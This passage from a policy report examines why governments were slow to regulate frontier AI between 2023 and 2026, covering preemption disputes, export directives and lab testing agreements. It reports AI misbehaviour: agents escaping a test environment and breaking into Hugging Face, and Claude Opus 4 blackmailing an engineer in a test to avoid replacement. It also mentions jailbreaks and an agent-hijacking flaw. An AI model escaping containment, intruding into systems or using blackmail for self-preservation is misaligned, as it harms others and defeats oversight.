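*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the hearings that Blumenthal chaired in 2023 and 2024, describes how industry witnesses often presented AI's development as unavoidable, which may have lowered expectations for legislation. An executive from the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Blumenthal came to think that Congress would not pass a law to slow AI down. The study shows how the participants talked, but it cannot show whether different testimony would have produced a bill. The senators may have doubted a bill's prospects for other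 reasons and found the language of inevitability convenient.

In 2025 the main question in Congress became whether to stop states from regulating AI. On 14 May, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws (*AI Legislative Update* (2025)). They put it in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The House passed the bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Later that year, Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the defence bill but gave up.

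If the moratorium had become law, it would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act for a decade without imposing comparable duties. The wait for a binding rule on safety frameworks could then have been much longer than 27 months.

President Trump took a different approach in December 2025, with an executive order on national AI policy. According to CSIS, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal money for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, but it can make legislators expect a lawsuit. *Between Niti and Nyaya* reports that one North Carolina legislator named litigation as one of the two big challenges for AI legislation.

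### The federal drafts of 2026

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override state rules it considered cumbersome. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill on 4 June, two days after news of an executive order that set up only voluntary government reviews of new models. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that Illinois's legislature had also just passed its frontier AI bill.

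The draft Great American AI Act would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, as California does. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the sponsors said they were "federalizing" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the text did not distinguish this from overriding them. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)).

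The sponsors revised the frontier provisions for seven weeks and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The revised bill puts increasing duties on three tiers of developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
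| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Let a licensed outside organisation assess its safeguards continuously |

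The bill would go further than any of the state laws. It would let the Commerce Secretary restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could challenge the order, and the government would have to justify it. Of the American bills discussed here, this one comes closest to Anthropic's original promise to pause, although the restrictions would be triggered by an official's decision rather than a test result.

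The bill would also give a new under secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and write rules for licensing the outside organisations. Even if it were signed in December 2026, it would not take full effect until well into 2027.

The revision won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill (Capitol Releases). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed the improvement but wanted critical changes (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. That month the bill's Democratic sponsor joined other members in urging House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer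 Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

In the Senate, the majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a legal duty to design their models to try to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though that decision could be challenged in court. The bill would also override state laws. The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have, and they had published no text.

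Cruz had already cancelled one committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by late September. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement, so the committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Another Republican, John Kennedy, proposed a much narrower bill requiring companies to control a "kill switch" for their models. He thought a broader law was impossible before the election and unlikely in the lame duck session, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

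The FRONTIER Act has only until 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, to become law. Congress can pass many bills in its final weeks. Two weeks before the previous Congress ended, the Washington Examiner counted 137 laws, half of the final total.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the differences between state laws. The new majority will decide which bills get hearings, so committees should no longer be the main obstacle to Democratic proposals. It will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what it passes.

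### How the preemption dispute delays a law

Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter. Supporters of a federal recombinant DNA law disagreed over it in the 1970s, and it is now central to the debate about AI. Every major federal proposal in 2026 combined new duties for developers with limits on state laws, because each part attracts votes that the other loses.

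Supporters of preemption argue that a model built in one state reaches users in all 50. The commentary *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in Bloomberg Government, adds that people's protection should not depend on where they live. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the June draft, warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China overtake the United States (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*).

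The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is still small, since there are only three and they largely overlap. The Consumer Federation of America points out that most AI bills never become law and so burden nobody. But 219 new state AI laws in a single year is not trivial, even if many are minor or apply only to government agencies. The three frontier laws could also diverge as legislators amend them.

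Opponents of preemption mostly accept the case for a federal law, but they want it to set a minimum that states can exceed, not a maximum. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that overriding the states would be a "generational mistake" because they have acted on technology while Congress stalled. Under preemption, states cannot fill the gap if the federal rules prove too weak or go out of date, and Congress may take years to return to the subject. A time limit on preemption, such as the three years in the June draft, reduces this risk but makes the rules less predictable for companies.

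It also matters how much state law a bill would override. The June draft covered laws on "development", a word that could reach far beyond catastrophic risk. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It would leave in place state laws on how people and businesses use AI, on protecting minors and on state purchasing. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption clause targets.

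Each new state law can also make a federal compromise harder. Suppose a senator who wants strict rules values the existing state laws at 5 and a federal law that would replace them at 8, a gain of 3. If the states then strengthen their laws until they are worth 9 to that senator, the same federal bill becomes a loss. A senator who wants to spare companies from state rules now has more reason to pass it. The federal bill has to become stricter to keep the first senator's vote, and may lose the second senator's as a result.

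A federal law that left state laws in place would avoid this dispute, but the second senator would get nothing in return for new duties. A ban on state laws without new federal duties would offer the first senator nothing, which helps explain the 99 to 1 vote. Either side may also prefer to wait if it expects the next election to strengthen its position. There is no direct evidence that anyone waited for this reason in the autumn of 2026, and the Senate negotiators also disagreed about other issues, such as who should test the models.

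The dispute has delayed a federal law, but it may have sped up state ones. States are free to act until Congress does, and state legislators who want rules have a reason to pass them before a federal law stops them from doing so. Congress can also copy from state laws. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, for instance, is close to California's.

### Causes the record supports

Most of the federal bills in the ICML paper never left committee, and a bill in the Senate normally needs votes from both parties. Procedure explains where bills stop better than it explains why. A committee chairman can schedule a hearing within weeks, and Cruz gave reasons for not doing so that were unrelated to the rules, first another priority and then a lack of agreement. California's procedure did not prevent the legislature from passing SB 1047 quickly.

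Party control plausibly explains some of the pattern, but not all of it. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws, but they also did in Massachusetts, where the bill was still pending. SB 1047 failed because a Democratic governor vetoed it, though its author was a Democratic senator, and both federal efforts of 2026 had sponsors or negotiators from each party. *How new issues become polarized* (2026) examines state AI policy between 2019 and 2022, when legislatures considered more than 150 measures while Congress was gridlocked, and finds that the issue was already becoming partisan. That makes it harder to win support from both parties in Washington, but it does not explain particular failures.

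The conflict between federal and state power is the best-documented explanation for the absence of a federal law. Senators and representatives argued over it in public, the sponsors of the House draft rewrote their bill because of it, and the president signed an order about it. But it cannot explain the absence of a law before 2025, because preemption was hardly an issue until states had frontier laws.

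Newsom gave uncertainty about risk as a reason for his veto and commissioned a report. Legislators then built a law around the report's emphasis on transparency. This case fits Collingridge's dilemma better than the overall dates do, because a lack of knowledge delayed a binding rule by about a year. It is also evidence that legislators can work around uncertainty by first requiring companies to disclose what they know.

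The evidence that a lack of expertise in Congress stalled these bills is mostly indirect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that congressional staff are overworked and cannot match the expertise of specialists in the agencies they oversee. The gap between staff and frontier labs is probably at least as wide. But nobody has compared otherwise similar bills in committees with more and less technical knowledge. Congress had heard from many of the world's leading AI researchers by the end of 2023 and still passed no law on frontier AI, so more expertise would probably not have been enough to get a bill passed.

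A bill that dies in committee leaves no vote to analyse. Its opponents never have to give their reasons, and the record doesn't distinguish a member who privately thinks the labs' own safety frameworks are sufficient from one who wants stricter rules but has no time. This makes it especially hard to test the theory of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett that voluntary measures reduce demand for a law. Company influence is also hard to see, because the public can read the labs' letters about SB 1047 but not the conversations that preceded the removal of audits from SB 53.

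## How fast governments acted after the AI events of 2026

Several AI events in 2026 forced officials either to respond or to refuse publicly. Their decisions help to test three explanations for slow government action: a lack of evidence, a lack of legal powers and a lack of will. If officials lack evidence, one would expect them to act soon after someone demonstrates a danger. If they lack powers, one would expect them to ask the legislature for more, and if they lack the will, to leave existing powers unused and resist new ones.

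### From Mythos to the executive order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

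Some US officials already knew about the model because Anthropic had been discussing it with them. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting in Washington and warned them to protect their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They could act immediately because a warning needs no legal authority.

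Four weeks later, on 5 May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that companies should release models that might create vulnerabilities only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). This was a big change for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day.

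The draft order was much milder than Hassett's comparison with drugs had suggested. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked version under which developers could choose to show the government their models before release, with a 90-day window. It expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. Lab executives were already flying to Washington for the signing on 21 May when the White House cancelled it with about three hours' notice. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning to pass on worries that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

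Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk publicly denied pressing Trump to shelve the order, PYMNTS reported. One of Axios's sources gave a simpler reason for the cancellation, saying Trump "just hates regulation".

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic's announcement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualified. Some officials had wanted to make the framework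 compulsory, but Sacks secured a voluntary one and a shorter review period, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The White House said on 3 August that it had met the 60-day deadline. It would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)), so outsiders could not judge the result. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excluded open models, which anyone can download, and did not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" models it was supposed to cover.

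### The export-control directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get around some of Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release, to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the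 Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The evidence behind the directive seems to have been thin. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws Fable had found for the Amazon researchers. In the one case where Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the government did not publish the letter or its evidence, so outsiders have had to rely largely on the company's account.

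On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and that the arrangement resembled Anthropic's own limited release in April. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

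| Date in 2026 | Action by the US government | Days after the Mythos announcement | New legal duty for a lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Warns bank executives | 0 | No |
| 5 May | Announces three more testing agreements | 28 | No |
| 2 June | Orders agencies to design a voluntary framework | 56 | No |
| 12 June | Restricts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 | Yes, for Anthropic only |
| 30 June | Lifts the restrictions | 84 | Duty ends |
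| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary framework | 116 | No |
| 29 September | Signs a voluntary accord with six companies | 175 | No |

The only binding measure in the table came three days after the release of the models it restricted, and it lasted 18 days. The voluntary framework came almost four months after the Mythos announcement, largely because the White House spent the first two months deciding what kind of order it wanted.

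### Why an old power is quicker than a new law

Legislators can argue for years about what powers a statute should grant, and over whom. Once it passes, an official who wants to use those powers only has to decide that the facts fit. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control technologies that are essential to national security. Under the export regulations, the department can send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China, and does not make them public.

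The 2018 act also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department needed only the commerce secretary's signature and did not have to publish a draft or wait for comments. A similar power over every frontier lab would require a new statute. The FRONTIER Act would grant that power, but it was still in committee two months after its sponsors introduced it.

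The department acted quickly by using an old power, which may fit the new problem badly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal positions in the directive. The department appeared to treat an AI model itself as a controlled technology, whereas it had previously controlled only weights or source code. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it had none. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's authority.

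Export law also targets foreigners, although anyone can misuse a jailbreak. Read literally, the directive would have denied access to a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office but not to an American criminal. Because it applied to only one company, other labs could not learn from it what they had to do before releasing a similar model. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process.

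The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also applied an old power to AI, the authority over unfair and deceptive business practices that Congress gave it in 1938. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The inquiry's start date is too vague to count the delay in days, but the commission went from opening the inquiry to issuing compulsory demands in less than five months.

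A subpoena requires a company to hand over documents but doesn't require it to improve its safeguards. However, the FTC can treat a false public promise as deception, as it has long done with privacy policies. A lab that fails to do what its safety framework promises could therefore face a case under a law that doesn't mention AI. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The commission can act only when a company breaks its own promises or when it can show that a practice is unfair under general rules, so it cannot quickly impose the same testing schedule on every lab.

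### The refusal in September

By September, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow the development of frontier models, and OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes Washington's response. On 14 September, Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House. House Democrats arranged a private meeting on AI, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in, but Congress passed no AI legislation.

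On 29 September, 15 days after the "conspiracy" remark, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each board review the results. The text said it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Illinois will not make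 audits compulsory until 2028, so the accord could bring outside checks sooner if the companies keep their word.

The Associated Press compared this with two earlier crises in which Washington moved quickly. In 2008 President Bush signed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. The House had rejected an earlier version but passed a revised one within four days, after share prices plunged. In March 2020 Trump signed a relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after declaring a national emergency over Covid-19. Congress passed both laws in less time than the White House took to agree on a voluntary framework for AI.

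In both of those crises, though, the damage was under way and visible from day to day. The laws mostly handed out money instead of restricting an industry, and the president wanted them. None of this was true in September 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". The break-in at Hugging Face was apparently not such a moment, perhaps because few voters noticed any harm from it.

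### The case for holding back

The administration's main argument was that if American limits slowed American labs while Chinese labs carried on, companies that Washington cannot inspect would develop the dangerous abilities anyway. The United States would then have given up its lead and gained little safety. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for AI bills, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect China to follow an American example (White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*).

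Events that spring gave this argument some support. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, as Axios reported, so one company's restraint had gained only about a month. In June Anthropic tested Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and found that it could produce the results that had alarmed the government. Strong models also help defenders, and delaying these models may leave software flaws unrepaired for longer. Anthropic had written in April that Mythos was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep their lead.

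Evidence also supported the fear of overregulation. The administration's own directive led a company to switch off products for users worldwide because of a jailbreak that may have added nothing to an attacker's abilities. A 90-day review would also have been a real burden. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, quote the policy analyst Neil Chilson's point that companies had recently released six models in three months. They also acknowledge that officials can favour some companies over others when they use secret tests to help choose which ones get early access. Sacks added that existing law holds AI companies responsible for harmful products, and the FTC's inquiry partly supports his claim.

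These arguments are strongest against rules that slow development, such as a long review before release, and much weaker against a duty to disclose test results or report incidents, which takes a lab little time and gives a Chinese competitor little useful information. The June directive also supports settling the rules early. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned 17 days before it that without an orderly process, the government would respond to a threat with whatever it could "cook up in short order".

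### The calls from abroad in November

Other leaders were more willing than Trump to call for limits, but they did not adopt binding rules either. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They did not agree on deadlines or a limit on acceptable risk, and each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

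On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A year is fast for diplomacy, but if METR's current trend holds, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about tenfold in that time. The framework would also still need national laws to bind companies.

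A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that these international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026).

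Britain is a difficult case for all three explanations. Its government did not lack evidence, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release. Burnham's party won a large parliamentary majority in 2024 and could probably pass a bill. The prime minister also spoke as though the matter was urgent. A plausible reason for waiting is that most frontier labs are in the United States or China, and a country acting alone might lose investment without making those labs much safer. The American argument over China is based on the same worry about acting alone, though Burnham concluded that countries should negotiate and Trump that America should press ahead.

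### Evidence, powers or will

Lack of evidence explains little of the American response to Mythos. Officials knew about the model before the public did and issued a warning the same day. Their strongest measure came after a report that Anthropic could largely discount. But evidence changed policy, since the White House probably would not have considered vetting models in May without Mythos. CSIS concludes that the administration's opposition to regulation remained firm but reached its limits when a model crossed a threshold that voluntary frameworks had not provided for.

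That evidence concerned hacking, whereas the warnings in September were also about AI escaping human control. Sacks, for example, called the idea that AI would soon wipe out humanity a "hoax". So the refusal in September came partly from a dispute about evidence, and the government had made such disputes harder to settle. A June letter on Senator Ted Budd's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The NSA's tests were classified, and legislators cannot easily persuade colleagues with results that none of them may see.

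The government could stop a release within three days, if the directive was lawful, but it probably could not make every lab submit its models for review, so a lasting scheme needs a statute. This gap does not seem to have been what held officials back, since the White House, instead of asking Congress to fill it, wrote into its order that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. Money and staff may have been a greater limit in practice. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the testing centre's annual budget at about $10 million, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

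A lack of will is the explanation for the delay that best fits the sequence of events. The export powers dated from 2018, and in May 2025 the same administration announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that used them to control model weights. Thirteen months later, it used those powers more broadly than Biden had. The law had barely changed by then, but officials had become much more worried about hacking. The administration seems to have acted once it was willing to, though it could act quickly only where it already had the power.

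Trump and Sacks stated their objections before the decisions in question, which gives some independent support to "lack of will" as an explanation. Without such evidence the explanation can be empty, because any failure to act looks like a lack of will afterwards. But the administration and its supporters were divided. Bessent reportedly wanted the May order signed, and days before the cancelled ceremony Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing compulsory. A personal quarrel may also have played a part in the directive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. However, Mayer Brown reports that another developer limited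 the release of its new models on 26 June at the government's request, which is evidence against this.

One year under one president is too little evidence to separate these causes fully. Trump personally made several key decisions, so another president with the same evidence and powers might have acted differently, or might have asked Congress for a law and failed to get 60 votes in the Senate. It was also an election year, and no AI incident had yet killed large numbers of people in a way that voters could see. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will provide a better test, because its majority will have changed while the president and his legal powers stay the same.

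Kornbluh proposes a statute that would make the law depend less on officials' willingness to act. It would set firm deadlines for an agency to write its rules, and default rules would take effect if the agency missed a deadline, as Congress once arranged for hazardous waste. Deadlines seem to have sped up workplace safety rules, but Congress would first have to pass the statute.

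## How lab policy teams inform officials

US officials could warn the banks about Mythos on the day of its announcement partly because Anthropic had already told the government about the model. A lab's policy team handles such conversations, briefing officials, proposing rules, answering consultations and lobbying. Its staff know things officials need to know, such as what an unreleased model can do, but they work for a company that any new rules would bind.

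Most of the evidence about this work comes from the companies themselves. It shows what they offered officials, but rarely whether officials read, believed or used it. California's SB 53 is a partial exception because its text cites the labs' voluntary frameworks, but the record does not show whose arguments persuaded legislators.

### The main channels

Testimony to a legislature is the most public way for labs to inform officials. On 25 July 2023, eight weeks before Anthropic published its first safety policy, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the company had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said existing models could supply some of the knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks, though unreliably, and he thought they might supply all of it within two or three years. The senators could question him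 in public but could not check the finding, because Anthropic withheld the dangerous details. Anthropic's later tests neither confirmed the danger nor ruled it out, so the forecast is still hard to judge.

A private briefing can include those details. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had already briefed several US officials on the biology study. But nobody else can correct what officials hear in private. Anthropic's rebuttal of the jailbreak report on Fable 5, for example, appeared only after the government had restricted the model.

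System cards give officials the same information as everyone else. The card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a test in which the model read fictional emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. An official could learn from the card that a leading model was capable of blackmail, but could learn little about how often a model would do this outside a scenario researchers had built to provoke it.

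Anthropic's newer Risk Reports are more ambitious. As the company explained in February 2026, they describe how a model's abilities, the specific ways it might cause harm and the current safeguards fit together, and give an overall judgement of the risk. They must also address any gap between what Anthropic does and what it thinks the whole industry should do, partly because the company hopes publicity will lead to better policy. Anthropic can redact passages for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but in some circumstances it must show outside experts all or nearly all of the text and let them review its reasoning publicly. In February its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trials.

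Labs also publish technical papers together through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. One paper, from November 2024, describes the components of a safety framework, such as identifying risks, testing for them and deciding who inside the company is responsible. Legislators can learn from a joint paper which practices several competitors already accept, and so which duties those companies would find awkward to oppose. They can learn little from it about where the companies disagree, because the members publish it together.

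Competition law limits how far this cooperation can go. OpenAI has asked for legal certainty that labs may share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls this a request for an antitrust safe harbour. Existing protections for sharing information about cyberattacks cover narrow, factual data, such as the traces an intruder leaves. Sharing methods and plans is closer to coordinating how an industry operates, and companies could use the safe harbour to agree on when to release products.

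The last channel is draft legislation. In 2026 Anthropic wrote its policy proposals up as a federal bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who explained that policymakers had wanted to know what the proposals would look like as a bill. An official can see from draft text exactly what a company would accept, down to the number of deaths that would justify blocking a model. The text also saves an overworked office months of drafting, so the office has a reason to start from the company's version.

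### How a testing agreement works

Officials hear the company's own account through all of these channels, whereas an agreement to test models lets the government check for itself. The US AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed CAISI, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has its own arrangements with labs and often works with its US counterpart.

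A lab first gives the institute access to a new model, ideally some weeks before release. The testers usually reach the model over the internet, as a customer would, and do not receive its weights. They also need a version without safeguards, because ordinary access would mainly show them what the model refuses to do. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 that they had given government testers such versions, along with details of how the safeguards worked.

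Government AI safety institutes also run their own tests of labs' models. The US and UK institutes published their first joint exercise, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development and compared it with earlier models. They also tested its safeguards, and the US testers found that jailbreaks already available online got past the built-in ones in most of their attempts.

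Next, the institute privately tells the lab what it found so that the lab can fix any flaws. In 2025 CAISI discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could have taken control of the session. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. Government testing made this one product safer without any new law.

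The public may learn little of what the institutes find. They published long reports on two models in late 2024, but a lab's system card may contain only a short summary of their findings. A legislator who wants to cite government findings in a debate therefore depends on the institute's willingness to publish. CAISI was reportedly told in 2026 to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, which would leave legislators without that source.

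Neither institute can compel a lab to submit a model for testing, provide a version without safeguards, delay a release until the tests are finished or fix a problem. In April 2024, months after leading companies had agreed at a summit in Britain to pre-release testing, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the British institute access to their models before release. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under its export powers, which do not depend on its testing agreements.

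The one advantage government testers have over private ones is access to secret intelligence about weapons and hostile states. Khan points out that this advantage is still partly theoretical. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, would need staff with security clearances, channels for receiving classified material from other agencies, and classified computers on which to run the models. Khan says the House draft of June 2026 implies funding of roughly $100 million a year. Even with that much money, experts would be the scarcest resource. Computing power would be a smaller problem, because testing a model costs far less than training one.

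### Why test results did not persuade governments

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and reviewed how well the original had worked. Anthropic had hoped the original would force the company to build safeguards on time and that other labs would copy the policy. When a model reached a dangerous level, Anthropic planned to use the test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also hoped governments would be ready to help by the time one company could no longer provide the necessary safeguards alone.

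Anthropic judged that two of its hopes for its safety policy had largely come true. Having to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed it to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic also said such policies had informed the laws in California, New York and the EU.

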